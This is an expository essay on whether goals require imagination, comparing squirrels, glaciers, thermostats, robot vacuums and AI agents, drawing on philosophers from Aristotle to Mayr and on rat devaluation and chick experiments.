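# Whether goals require imagination, in living things, glaciers and autonomous machines

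## What is meant by a goal, and the cases in dispute

A goal is a state of affairs that something acts to bring about or maintain. Hardly anyone doubts that people have goals. A woman who means to have dinner on the table by eight has one and can say what it is. Biologists, philosophers and engineers also speak of the goals of animals, cells and machines, but they disagree about whether such statements are literally true and what would make them so. On one view, a thing has a goal only if it can imagine the outcome, or at least contains something that stands for it. Others require only a mechanism that corrects deviations, a history of natural selection, a body that keeps itself alive, or an observer who predicts the thing well by treating it as if it wanted something.

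Squirrels show why the disagreement is hard to settle. Many of them bury nuts and dig them up when food runs short. Chow (2023), in *Flying squirrels, hidden treasures*, describes this as preparing for times of low supply, much as a person might put chocolate aside for a later craving. The comparison is natural and possibly wrong. A young squirrel that has never been through a winter stores food all the same, and Literary Hub's *Instinct vs. Insight*, an extract from a book on foresight, concludes that instinct drives the behaviour, and likens it to the fat that whales lay down before a migration. The brain researcher Sen Cheng takes the same line in a news release from Ruhr-Universität Bochum (2016): a squirrel would hoard, he says, even if it had been fed every winter of its life. (He offers this as an illustration; the release describes no experiment in which anyone fed squirrels for life.)

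Suppose a squirrel buries nuts without foreseeing winter. Someone who thinks it still has a goal will probably point to the result, a store of food for January. But a glacier's movement also has a result, as the ice creeps down its valley under its own weight, passes around rock in its way, and reaches the bottom. If the squirrel can have a goal without foresight, something else must distinguish it from the ice. If a goal requires foresight, the squirrel may have no goal in burying nuts, and most other living things may have none either.

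The squirrel's caching is flexible, which makes the contrast less simple. *Fox Squirrels Match Food Assessment and Cache Effort to Value and Scarcity* reports that the animals spent about 8.5 seconds covering a buried nut in summer and 5.2 seconds in autumn, and about 7.1 seconds when other squirrels were present and 5.1 when they were alone. Undark's *The Power of Pondering the Future* (2022), a review of the book from which the Literary Hub extract comes, adds that several recent studies appear to document some foresight in animals. Still, a squirrel can adjust its digging to the season and the presence of other squirrels without imagining winter hunger. Much of the dispute is about whether a goal requires foresight or only flexibility.

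### Three senses of the word

Some of the dispute comes from the word "goal", which can mean what a thing is for, the end its behaviour tends toward, or an aim the thing represents to itself.

A thing's function is what it is for, and it has one because of design or selection. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, used a sandwich to separate function from aim in an online discussion of the brain. Somebody made the sandwich to be tasty and nourishing, he wrote, but the sandwich has no explicit goals for the future. Byrnes does have such goals, such as wanting his children to have a good life. Like the sandwich, he also has a function, because natural selection "designed" him for high inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, success in passing on copies of his genes, including through relatives). So a person can have both an aim and a function, and the two can differ in content, as they do here,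 since Byrnes's wish for his children is not about genes.

Behaviour is goal-directed, in the sense common among mid-twentieth-century biologists and philosophers, when it tends toward one end state from different starting points and despite disturbance. A goal in this sense depends on what a thing does. Only activities and processes can be goal-directed. The philosopher Samir Okasha points out in *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022) that one can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for but not what their goal is.

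The goal of a behaviour can differ from its function. Okasha discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright, published in 1973, of freshwater plankton that change depth during the day. Wright held that the goal of this movement, which an experimenter can establish with artificial lamps, is to keep the light around them roughly constant, and that its function is to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha thinks Wright had the biology slightly wrong, and that the benefit is more likely escape from predators. On either account, the plankton respond to light, but natural selection favoured the response because of something else that varies with light.

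A represented goal is a goal state that something inside the system stands for and that guides what the system does. Researchers on animal cognition tend to reserve "goal-directed" for behaviour like that of a rat working its way out of a maze, on the hypothesis that something like a belief and a desire produces it. They contrast this with an insect flying toward a lamp. The older literature would have called both goal-directed, so two people can disagree about the insect while agreeing on every fact about it. Settling the vocabulary would still leave open whether a dependable tendency toward an end is enough for having a goal, or whether the end must also be represented.

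Evolutionary biologists often mix the senses of "goal" on purpose, because it saves time. They may explain why a female rat kills malformed pups by saying that she knows the pups will not survive and does not want to waste resources on them. As Okasha notes, this treats the evolved organism as if it were a rational agent whose overall goal is survival and reproduction. The explanation describes an animal with an aim, although the evidence behind it concerns selection.

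### The cases

Seven cases are enough to bring out the differences between the theories.

A glacier flows downhill because of its weight. A thermostat compares a room's temperature with a stored value and switches the heating on or off, which keeps the room near that value. A bacterium, which has no nervous system, swims toward water with more oxygen. A squirrel stores food for a winter that it may never have seen. A person planning a meal considers several dishes that do not yet exist, picks one and buys the ingredients. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its dock when its battery runs low because its engineers built it to do so. An AI agent built on a language model (a program trained to predict text) uses tools such as a web browser to take many steps toward an outcome that a user has described in a sentence or two.

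The meal planner comes closest to an agreed case, but not everyone accepts it. Okasha mentions the ethologist David McFarland, who argued in 1989 that not even human behaviour is truly goal-directed and that natural selection has programmed people to believe otherwise.

### Innate and learned, intrinsic and derived

People who want to distinguish the squirrel from the robot often use "built in" and "its own" interchangeably to describe the squirrel's goal, but the two phrases mean different things.

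An innate goal is one that a system has because of what it inherited or how it was built, without having learned or chosen it. To test whether an animal's goal is innate, an experimenter can withhold the relevant experience and see whether the behaviour appears anyway. In the nineteenth century Douglas Spalding raised swallows in boxes too small for them to stretch their wings, and the birds flew soon after he let them out. A young squirrel storing nuts in its first autumn is a natural experiment of the same type, because it has not yet lived through a winter.

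A goal is intrinsic if it belongs to a system because of the system's own organisation or its own stake in the outcome, and derived if people attribute it to the system only because a designer or user has it. A deprivation experiment could not show which kind a goal is, because such experiments test where a behaviour comes from, and this distinction concerns whose goal it is.

The robot vacuum shows that whether a goal is innate and whether it is intrinsic are separate questions. Its tendency to return to the dock is innate by any reasonable standard, because the factory installed it and the machine did not have to learn it. Whether the goal is intrinsic can be argued either way. One can say that the goal is the manufacturer's, because the manufacturer wanted a vacuum that stays charged and the robot loses nothing if its battery dies. One can also say that it is the robot's own, because the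 battery reading and the steering are inside the robot, work when nobody is home, and would go on working if the company closed. The same dispute could arise over a learned goal. A vacuum that learned over some weeks which room gets dirtiest, and began to head there first, would have acquired a goal that no engineer put in, but people could still ask whether it belonged to the robot or to the household.

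Organisms are supposed to differ from machines because failure harms them. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, explain goals by how an organism maintains itself rather than, as is usual, by its evolutionary past. On such a view, a bacterium has a stake in finding oxygen that a robot vacuum does not have in finding its dock. Whether such a stake makes a goal intrinsic is in dispute. The opposing view is that natural selection built the bacterium just as engineers built the vacuum. The two cases differ in at least one way, because the engineers had aims that their product could inherit and natural selection has none.

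The AI agent fits the vocabulary badly. Its immediate task looks derived because it comes from a user. Its more general tendencies come from training, which is both how the system is built and how it learns, so the innate is hard to separate from the learned.

### From Aristotle's acorn to Mayr's program

An end comes after the activity that leads to it, so it is hard to see how it could explain that activity. This worry recurs throughout the history of the subject.

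Aristotle thought that living things have ends within them, whereas Plato had supposed that a craftsman shaped the world from outside. The textbook example is an acorn, which grows into an oak because that is the kind of thing it is. Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of Judgment* of 1790, called an organism a natural purpose, a thing that is in some way both cause and effect of itself. A tree produces another tree of its kind, grows by taking in foreign material, and has parts that keep one another going. The parts of a watch also work together, but they do not make or repair each other. Kant held that people have to think of organisms in this way to investigate them, but he did not conclude that nature in fact contains purposes.

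By the middle of the twentieth century, many biologists avoided the subject of goals. Colin Pittendrigh complained that his colleagues said a turtle came ashore *and* laid its eggs, for fear of saying that it came ashore *to* lay them. In 1958 he proposed the word "teleonomy" for the end-directedness of living things, so that biologists could describe it without suggesting that a future end causes the behaviour that leads to it.

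In an interview recorded for Web of Stories, Ernst Mayr, one of the leading evolutionary biologists of the twentieth century, complained that philosophers had used "teleological" for five entirely different things. The first was processes that reach an end point because of physical law, such as a stone falling to the floor or red-hot iron cooling to room temperature. Mayr called these teleomatic. The second was processes that move toward a goal under the guidance of a genetic program, and he took over the word "teleonomic" and reserved it for these. The third was adapted features such as the heart and the eye, which do useful work but do not themselves move toward an end point. The fourth was purposive behaviour based on planning, which he first thought strictly human but later extended to mammals and birds, giving the example of a pride of lions that splits in two to surround its prey. The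 fifth was cosmic teleology, a drive toward perfection in nature at large, which Mayr said does not exist.

Mayr used the program to answer the worry about time. Okasha explains that the program exists before the process begins, so it can cause what follows in the ordinary way. Mayr also allowed that programs may be "closed", with their instructions fixed by the genes, or "open" to information that the animal acquires, so a teleonomic process can include learning.

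Under Mayr's scheme, the glacier belongs with the stone, while the squirrel is goal-directed because it has a program. This answer depends on the idea of a program, which has not held up well. The philosopher Ernest Nagel objected in 1977 that the knee reflex is programmed, yet nobody would call it goal-directed. He also argued that if Mayr excluded processes for being automatic, Mayr would have to exclude the workings of a clock, which he wanted to count as goal-directed. Okasha adds the biological objection that genes respond to their surroundings at every stage and the genome is not a fixed store of instructions, so the "program" is at best a metaphor. He thinks a view like Mayr's might survive if the program were replaced by an inner state that represents the end, consciously or not. The squirrel, and possibly the bacterium, would then again have to represent its end to count as having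 a goal.

### What makes it a goal, whose it is, and how to tell

Nagel also objected to Mayr's definition because nobody who watches an animal can see its program, yet people judge reliably whether its behaviour has a goal. He concluded that the judgement must rest on something else, and that the definition should too. Okasha points out that this confuses what makes something a goal with how anyone can tell that it is one. A doctor may recognise measles by the rash, although what makes it measles is the virus. Similarly, persistent behaviour might be the best evidence for a goal without being what makes something a goal.

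It can also be unclear whether a goal belongs to a whole system or only to one of its parts. If the goal of a swallow's migration is to reach a warmer place, one can equally say that this is the swallow's goal. But the regulation of water in the blood also has an end state, and it would be odd to say that the person aims at it. Byrnes drew his contrast when discussing a part of this kind, which he calls the Steering Subsystem (essentially the hypothalamus and brainstem). He held that it was designed to accomplish goals but has no explicit goals for the future, although the person whose brain it is does. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* similarly claims that developers could build an AI system that achieves long-run goals even though the core components that do the work do not "want" any long-run goal. If that is right, finding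 no aim in the language model at the centre of an agent would not settle whether the whole agent has one, nor would finding an aim in the whole agent show that the model has one.

A young squirrel that stores food before its first winter shows that squirrels can do this without expecting winter from experience. But an older squirrel might have the same instinct and also expect winter, and its behaviour in October could look exactly the same, so the young squirrel is only limited evidence on how to tell whether an animal has such an expectation.

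## The argument that a goal must be imagined

Many people would say that everything turns on whether the older squirrel expects winter. If she foresees hunger, she buries nuts to prevent it, and if she foresees nothing, she merely buries nuts. The reasoning behind this runs roughly as follows:

1. A goal concerns a state of affairs that does not yet exist.
2. What does not exist cannot cause behaviour.
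3. So, if a goal explains behaviour, something that exists now must stand for the goal state.
4. Only imagination can provide something that stands for a state that does not exist.
5. So whatever has a goal imagines it.

The third line should follow from the first two, and the fifth from the third and fourth. If the argument works, biologists who speak of the goals of bacteria are speaking figuratively, since hardly any of them would say that bacteria have imagination.

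### Whether something present must stand for the goal

The first two lines restate the worry about time that Mayr tried to answer with his program. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness*, an introduction to the theory of control systems, a Newtonian scientist would find the influence of a future state on the present almost mystical.

The first premise is true of most goals, but some goals are to maintain a state that already exists. A thermostat does this in a room that has reached 20 degrees, and so does a person who is trying to stay married. One can save the premise by saying that such goals concern the coming hours or years. A goal also covers a range of possible outcomes rather than one particular future event. In *Where do goals come from?*, the roboticists Rolf and Asada (2014) define a goal as a set of equivalent states of the world that an agent desires to achieve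 by its own action. For example, the woman who wants dinner on the table by eight would probably accept many different dinners.

The second line is hard to deny, because goals often go unmet. If she burns the dinner and orders pizza, she still went to the shop because she meant to cook, and no home-cooked dinner ever existed to cause the trip. The philosopher Matthew Tugby, in *Teleology* (2024), answers the worry about backward causation in a similar way. A knife can have the function of cutting even if nobody ever cuts anything with it, so its function cannot depend on a future cut.

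Even if a future state does not cause the behaviour, it does not follow that the goal must be imagined. Something present or past causes the behaviour, but that cause might not represent anything. *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (McShea and Babcock, 2024) describes a torpedo that homes in on the sound of a ship. The sound surrounds the torpedo wherever it goes, so the torpedo can start from many places and get back on course after a knock. Similarly, a dung beetle uses the Milky Way to keep rolling its ball in a straight line over rough ground, away from the dung pile, where other beetles might steal it. In both cases, something large and always present guides the movement, and neither case seems to require a picture of the destination.

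Other writers identify a different present cause. In feedback theories, it is a measured error. Barandiaran and Rama treat a goal as a temporary attractor, a pattern toward which an organism's loop of sensing and moving settles.

McShea and Babcock think that human wanting is different. One of them describes deciding to clear the pine cones from his front yard. Picturing the clean yard, he looks for his shoes and coat, stops for a snack, deals with a text message, and eventually goes out to clear it. Nothing in the house emits a field that guides him toward a yard without pine cones, so it is natural to think that something in his head keeps him on course.

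### The cat at the empty mousehole

The best evidence for the third line comes from goals whose object is missing. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), a founding paper of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), defined a goal by the final relation, in time or space, that the behaving thing reaches with another object or event. In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler objected, in *Thoughts on teleology*, that a cat may wait at an empty mousehole just as it would if a mouse were inside. The cat cannot have a spatial relation to a mouse that does not exist, so no such relation can explain why it waits. An inner state that represents a mouse could explain it, because a state can represent something that is not there, just as a wanted poster can describe a man who has died.

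Tugby, who traces the problem to a 1950 paper by Taylor, adds other cases. A homing missile may chase decoys and miss its target, yet destroying the target still seems to have been its goal. Scientists may search for an element that does not exist. No route leads to that goal, so one cannot identify it by showing that the scientists would reach it by several routes.

In *Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons*, the philosopher Mark Okrent makes a related argument about animals that find what they are looking for, such as a lion hunting a buffalo. The lion's movements depend on where she perceives the buffalo to be, rather than on its actual position, because she may misjudge that position or fail to notice the buffalo. They also depend on what she wants at the time. Unlike a healthy heart, which always pumps blood, a lion near a buffalo sometimes hunts and sometimes sleeps, so something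 inside her must differ between the two occasions.

Someone who wants to do without representations can explain a cat's waiting at an empty mousehole by saying that the sight and smell of the hole set off an instinct or a habit of waiting, which would have ended in a catch if a mouse had been there. This explanation does not need an actual mouse, because it refers only to what would have happened. But it leaves unclear what the cat is waiting for, because the cat would probably have pounced on a vole too.

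Tugby illustrates the difficulty with his baby son, who must sometimes have cried at night while his parents slept through it. Nobody came, so we cannot tell from the outcome whether he was crying for milk, play or a cuddle. Tugby thinks there ought to be a fact about what the baby was crying for, and that a theory based only on behaviour has trouble accounting for it. A representation would account for it, since the baby was crying for milk if he had milk in mind.

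That is a real advantage, but it requires explaining why the cat's inner state stands for a mouse, and not for any small furry animal or for nothing at all. Many philosophers answer in terms of biological purpose. On their view, called teleosemantics, a state can be mistaken about mice only because it is supposed to do something. If so, some purposes must come before any representation. Okrent accepts this and builds his theory on it. In his theory, the lion's desires explain her hunting, but she could have no desires without natural ends such as staying alive, which she can have without anyone representing them.

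A defender of the third line can reply that these earlier purposes are only functions, and that goals begin with representation. This is a reasonable way to use the word "goal", but it makes the third line true in one sense of the word, and perhaps only in that sense.

### What psychologists and AI researchers mean by a goal

Psychologists generally define a goal as a kind of mental representation. LibreTexts' *Motives and Goals*, a textbook chapter, calls it "the cognitive representation of a desired state". Elliot and Fryer (2008) reviewed past uses of the term and proposed that a goal is "a cognitive representation of a future object" that an organism is committed to approach or avoid. According to Gollwitzer, Kappes and Oettingen (2011), behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner instead used the word to mean only a powerful incentive in the animal's surroundings, such as food or a sudden loud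 noise. A definition can clarify which of these a psychologist is studying, but it cannot prove that an animal without representations lacks goals in every other sense.

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) adopt Elliot and Fryer's definition in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of research on AI agents that set their own goals. They draw three consequences from it. First, only something that represents goals can behave in ways that depend on them. Second, because a goal's object lies in the future, goals are "cognitive imagination of future possibilities", and behaviour that depends on them is proactive rather than reactive. Third, because the organism is committed to the goal, the representation directly influences what it does.

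The formal version of the definition is more modest. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Colas and colleagues define a goal for such a program as a pair, g = (z, R), where z is a compact description of the target and R is a function that measures progress toward it. The description might be the coordinates of a spot in a maze, an image, or an instruction to find a red object. The program's policy is the rule that determines its next action based on the current situation and z.

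This formula doesn't require the program to run through possible futures before it acts, although some programs do. So "imagination" here may mean only having a description of the target. Colas and colleagues are most interested in a further ability, inventing new targets. They call an agent "autotelic" if it generates its own goals as well as pursuing them.

### Four things that "imagined" can mean

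The fourth line of the argument is that only imagination can provide something that stands for an absent state. This looks false on any ordinary meaning of "imagination". A shopping list stands for groceries that nobody has bought yet, and the paper does not imagine them. A person wrote the list, but a young squirrel might inherit a description of a buried nut without anyone having composed that description. Whether this counts as imagining depends on how strictly we define the word, and people who say that goals must be imagined may have any of four conditions in mind.

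In the weakest sense, a goal is a set point, such as the stored temperature in a thermostat. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, gives a bodily example in *Intentions and Goals*. A newborn that is too hot may sweat, pant and stretch out, and one that is too cold may curl up and shiver. Minsky describes this as a system that reduces the difference between the present condition and a normal one, but says people do not recognise such processes in themselves as goals.

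A stored description of the target is more demanding, because it can contain several features of the outcome and how they fit together. Minsky's model is the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell, Clifford Shaw and Herbert Simon developed in 1957. In his simplified account, the program compared a description of the present situation with a description of the desired one and listed the differences. It then applied a technique for reducing the most serious difference, and if that made things worse, it went back and tried another technique. A student in Minsky's imagined dialogue asks whether a list of desired properties would be enough. Minsky answers that this is a matter of degree, because nobody could specify every aspect of a situation.

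Although the program had a description of its goal, it also could not, by itself, simulate outcomes several steps ahead, so it could not take a step that caused a loss now but led to a larger gain later. A child who has put a block where it prevents her from finishing an arch has to remove it, but a program that only reduces visible differences from its goal may never do so.

Simulation means producing several possible futures and comparing them. In Minsky's example, Joan is in Boston and has to present a proposal in New York the next day. She first thinks of flying, which would get her there in little more than an hour. Then she imagines the trip, including the parking and the security line, and decides on the train. It takes four hours, but she can work on board and it stops near her destination. *On Goal-Models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, contrasts two cases that help show when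 such comparison is useful. A rocket fixed on a target only needs to check whether it is on course and correct itself. A high school student who wants to run a large company is too far from the goal to steer toward it this way, and has to choose between plans by how likely each is to succeed.

The most demanding condition is conscious imagery, which would require Joan to see the station or hear the announcements in her mind. Some people cannot form mental images at will, a condition that the neurologist Adam Zeman and his colleagues named "aphantasia" in 2015. These people still make appointments, cook meals and plan careers. Ed Catmull, who co-founded the animation studio Pixar and was its president for many years, is one of them, and he clearly had goals when he ran the studio.

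Aphantasia is evidence against the claim that a goal must be consciously pictured, even though many people with aphantasia have visual dreams and some may form images without being aware of them. Dreaming in images is not the same as picturing a goal while planning, and an unconscious image would not meet a requirement for conscious imagery. Aphantasia is not evidence against the broader claim that a goal must be imagined, because people with aphantasia who think about the future in words or facts may well be simulating outcomes.

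Consciousness may not be necessary even for settling on a goal. Noba's *Motives and Goals* reports that people can commit to a goal without much conscious deliberation, and sometimes infer the commitment from their own behavior. For example, someone who works hard in a kickboxing class may conclude from her effort that she cares about staying fit.

The argument supports only the weaker conditions. It requires something present that stands for an absent state, and a set point is enough if it counts as standing for a temperature. This holds even when the outcome never occurs. A thermostat in a house with a broken window may run the heating all night without the room ever reaching 20 degrees, and the stored value still explains why the heating runs. The cat probably needs a richer description than a single number if there is to be a fact about whether it is after a mouse or a vole, but the argument's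 five lines don't show that it must also compare possible futures. Some mathematical results suggest that a system that reliably reaches many distant goals may need a model of the world from which it can predict, but that would be a different argument, about what success requires.

### Goals that nobody imagined

A newborn begins to suck when something touches its lips, and it gets milk. A person who has missed a night's sleep tends to sleep longer the next night. Both behaviors seem directed at something, but it is hard to believe that the newborn pictures a full stomach or the sleeper eight hours of sleep. So it seems there can be goals without imagination.

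For suckling, a defender of the argument can deny that there is a goal. *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, has a useful comparison, a chameleon that catches a fly with its tongue. One could say that the chameleon wants the fly and thinks that flicking its tongue is the way to get it. But suppose that a single mechanism links the position of the fly to the movement of the tongue. Bennett expects thoughtful people to respond, "Oh, so that's all it was!", and he takes their response as evidence that the explanation by wants and beliefs was wrong. If suckling is a reflex as simple as that, one can say the same about the newborn. (Bennett's test is about wants and beliefs, so the reflex could still have the function of feeding the child.)

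That reply works less well for sleep. The body makes up for at least some lost sleep, and it can do so after many kinds of disturbance, which is the sort of flexibility that first led people to speak of goals. If whatever keeps track of lost sleep counts as a representation, then sleep regulation has a goal, but "imagined" now covers a process that goes on in unconscious people. If it does not count, a defender of the argument must say that sleep regulation has no goal, and the only reason for saying so is the disputed requirement that goals be imagined.

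In the comments on *The beginnings of purpose*, a 2020 post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, the blogger wavers over whether a goal must be imagined. The post discusses an essay in which the biologist Michael Levin and the philosopher Daniel Dennett argue that even single cells have goals, without being conscious. One reader says that the goal of making toast belongs to whoever arranged the toaster's mechanism, not to the toaster. The blogger replies that this is why he has hesitated to say that evolved creatures have goals, since nothing there "imagined the goal beforehand". But he adds that a robot vacuum heading back to its charger starts actions on its own, unlike a toaster, and that after a while the goal seems to be the robot's. Similarly, he writes, squirrels have an instinctive goal of collecting nuts, which is theirs even though it evolved. He then admits that his thoughts seem muddled.

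As the discussion goes on, the blogger moves toward the opposite view. Another reader insists that there is no goal until somebody sets one, and the blogger grants that purpose without foresight is hard to tell apart from plain causation. He says his actions clearly have a purpose if he envisages a result and acts to bring it about, but it is less clear whether there is a purpose when nothing in the chain of causes envisaged the result. In his last comment he settles on "apparent purpose", which people can recognise afterwards even if the organism has no conception of it.

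His two answers about the squirrel address different questions. He first asked which thing starts and steers the behaviour, and later asked whether anything foresaw the outcome. Someone who thinks only the second question matters will agree with his final answer, but the thread contains no argument for dropping the first.

### Imagining without pursuing

People imagine many things they never try to bring about, such as winning the lottery, shouting at the boss, or losing control of the car on a bridge. Gollwitzer (2018), in *The Goal Concept*, mentions research that compares pleasant fantasies about a desired future with "mental contrasting", in which people set that future against the present reality that stands in its way. The research treats these as different ways of dealing with a goal, which would make little sense if imagining an outcome were the same as being committed to it. Rolf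 and Asada exclude mere wishes for another reason. A sunny day that someone longs for is not a goal, because nothing that person does could bring it about.

This does not strictly refute the argument, which concludes only that whatever has a goal imagines it, not that whatever someone imagines is a goal. Elliot and Fryer distinguish goals from other imagined things by including commitment in their definition. Minsky distinguishes them by requiring a running process, so an imagined description becomes an active goal when the process keeps changing conditions until they fit the description.

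Still, the objection shows that imagination cannot be what makes an outcome a goal. Two people may picture the same marathon finish line, yet only one of them goes out running. The difference lies in how the picture is connected to what she does. This raises the question of whether something much simpler than a picture, such as a stored temperature, could be connected to action in the same way.

### Where the preferences come from

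Suppose a woman imagines three careers and chooses the one that seems most secure. She must already have preferred security. Perhaps she chose that preference too, by imagining life with it and without it, but then she needed some other preference to judge between those lives. She cannot have gone on like this for ever, so at least one of her preferences did not come from a choice among imagined futures.

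Aristotle said that people deliberate about means, not ends. Minsky, who quotes him, thinks it is obvious that people have goals because brains evolved that way and people without goals could not compete. *On Goal-Models* suggests that people select goals that fit their idea of who they are. When a commenter asks where these identities come from, the answer is that each fits an earlier one, back to whatever the brain's chemistry once rewarded.

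The regress refutes the view that all goals begin with an imaginative choice, but not the five-line argument, because a creature could represent an outcome it never chose to want. For example, a squirrel might inherit both an expectation of winter and a dislike of hunger.

Rolf and Asada offer a way to fit unchosen wants and represented goals together. They propose that a goal does not create a desire but describes one that already exists in a lower-level system, such as one that delivers rewards. Their mathematics starts from a robot arm that has to reach a point. Leaving aside two terms for costs that depend only on the situation or only on the action, the reward is

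r(c, a) = −‖h(c) − f(a)‖²

where c is the situation, a is the action, h(c) is the goal that the situation calls for, and f(a) is the result of the action. The closer the result comes to the goal, the higher the reward. Rolf and Asada then go in the other direction and prove that, with the cost terms included, one can rewrite any reward or value function in this form.

The proof shows how goals could arise from rewards, but it also shows how easily a system can be described as having goals. If every reward function has some h and f that fit it, their existence is no evidence that the system itself represents its goal. For that, the system has to learn h and f or have them built in. In one of Rolf and Asada's experiments, an artificial learner did learn them. It had no particular task and was rewarded for visually striking input, and it learned to pick out its own hand and to represent objects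 as things to reach for.

Something must therefore ultimately favour some outcomes over others without first picturing them. If this also counts as a goal, the fifth line is false. Rolf and Asada would not call it a goal, because a general tendency to get more reward doesn't specify a particular result that would count as success. In their usage, a hungry newborn could be driven toward milk from the first day but acquire the goal of getting milk only later, once it had learned to recognise what it was after.

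## Tests for a represented outcome in animals and cells

A hungry rat presses a lever, and a food pellet drops into a tray. She may press because she expects the pellet and wants it, or the sight of the lever may simply trigger pressing because pressing has produced food in the past. Both explanations predict the same behaviour while conditions stay the same, so psychologists change something and see whether the pressing changes too.

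In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson set out two conditions for explaining an action by what the animal believes and wants. The action must depend on the animal's knowledge that the action produces the outcome, and on how much the animal values that outcome at the time. They defended these conditions in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995) against critics who thought them too strict.

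*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a test for each condition, citing experiments by Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. To find out whether a rat knows what pressing a lever does, experimenters train it to press for food pellets, then hand out the same pellets whether or not it presses. Rats then press less, which suggests that they had been tracking what pressing achieved. To find out whether the rat's pressing depends on the value of the food, they make the food less attractive and leave the lever as it was.

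### Spoiling the food

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) gave hungry rats two kinds of food. The rats earned one kind by pressing a lever and got the other regardless of what they did. The experimenters then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food and the others an aversion to the free food, by pairing the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes illness. (In *Stimulus control of habits*, which used the same method, rats had half an hour with 15 grams of sugar pellets and got the injection straight afterwards, on each of three days.) When the rats got the lever back, pressing it produced nothing. Rats averse to the earned food pressed less than rats averse to the free food.

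Both groups had learned to dislike a food, and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The difference between the groups therefore depended on whether the food they disliked was the one that pressing used to produce, and illness alone cannot explain it.

The last step withholds the pellets because, if they still dropped into the tray, each press would bring something disgusting, and even a rat with no expectations would learn to stop. Without pellets, no press has ever led to a nasty taste, so the rat has to combine two things it learned on separate occasions, that pressing brings these pellets and that these pellets are now bad. Any rat will eventually stop pressing a lever that delivers nothing. According to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, the mark of control by a goal is that the animal holds back the very first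 time it can act after the food has lost its value.

*Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* shows how misleading the test would be if the lever delivered food. Some rats previously given amphetamine kept pressing at the usual rate for a food they now disliked, as long as no food came. Once the lever delivered the food again, those given no second drug pressed less. Someone who had seen only that later session might have concluded that the rats had been acting on an expectation of the food all along.

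The rats in the 1981 experiment seem to have had an inner state that stood for a particular food, because they treated the lever differently depending on which of two foods had been devalued. This satisfies one of the four meanings of "imagined", a stored description, but it does not show that the rats compared possible futures. De Wit and Dickinson (2009) argue in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour* that learned associations can account for such decisions. The thought of a pellet may call to mind the action that used to produce it, or the thought of pressing may call to mind the pellet. Either link, together with the food's current value, would be enough to make a rat hold back from pressing. The procedure also does not test whether the rat has a conscious image of the pellet.

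### When practice makes a habit

The result changes if rats have pressed for long enough. In 1982 Adams reported that rats pressed less if they had earned 100 pellets before he spoiled the food, but not if they had earned 500. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* credits him with discovering the effect and refers to a long series of replications. Psychologists call the overtrained pressing a habit. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes a habit as behavior that may eventually get an animal to a goal, but that the animal performs without the goal in memory.

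Practice doesn't always have this effect, though. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) trained rats on schedules where food depended on the number of presses, and found that control by the outcome appeared to grow with training. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had worked a lever for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less if they drank some beforehand. The evidence for the effect is weaker still in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to produce habits in the laboratory, including attempts to replicate the one study in which extra training had seemed to work.

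Habits, when they form, are a problem for the claim that a goal must be represented. An overtrained rat presses the lever with the same movement as before and gets the same food. Yet the claim implies that her pressing had a goal in the first week and has none in the fifth, although nobody watching could have said when the goal disappeared. One can accept this, since people also act out of habit, as when they drive to their old office on the morning they start a new job. But it means that a rat can have a goal even when a particular action of hers does not.

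### The chicks and the retreating cup

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, changed the effect of approaching food rather than the food's value. He put forty hungry chicks, one at a time, in a narrow runway with a food cup they had learned to eat from. A light-sensitive device tracked the chick and moved the cup in the same direction. For half the chicks, the cup moved twice as far as they did. When one of these chicks walked toward the cup, the gap grew by the distance it had walked. Walking away shrank the gap by the same amount, so the chick could reach the food only by walking away from it. For the other chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did, so they had to walk further than usual but in the usual direction.

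Within each group, half the chicks saw only the cup move, and the other half saw all the visible surroundings move with it. Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, and one minute per trial to reach the food.

| What moved | Cup moved twice as far as the chick | Cup moved half as far |
|---|---|---|
| The cup alone | 35% of trials successful | 99% |
| All the visible surroundings | 22% | 94% |

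Most of the birds that needed to walk away chased the cup down the runway instead. In the moving surroundings, half of them never succeeded four times in a row, even when they started 7.6 centimetres from the food. Once Hershberger switched the device off, all four groups reached the cup on at least 96 per cent of trials, so the birds had not failed because they were weak or uninterested in eating.

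Some chicks found ways around the problem. When only the cup moved, glitter tape marked the spot where chick and cup would meet, and the birds first learned to walk to the tape. Then they began turning toward the food too early, and their performance declined again. Hershberger describes them walking away from the cup and pecking at the wall, then suddenly turning to lunge at the cup. One chick in the moving surroundings succeeded in 54 of its last 60 trials. It faced the wall with its head up and sidestepped until the tape was in front of it before looking down at the food.

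These results suggest that an ordinary chick crossing a yard to a dish may not know that walking will bring it nearer, although it looks as if it does. If its approach depended on that knowledge, a hundred trials in a runway where walking drove the food away should have corrected it, and for most of the birds they did not. Long-practised habit is also an unlikely explanation, because the chicks had done very little walking before the experiment. More probably, a hungry chick tends to move toward food that it sees, and in most places this brings it to the food.

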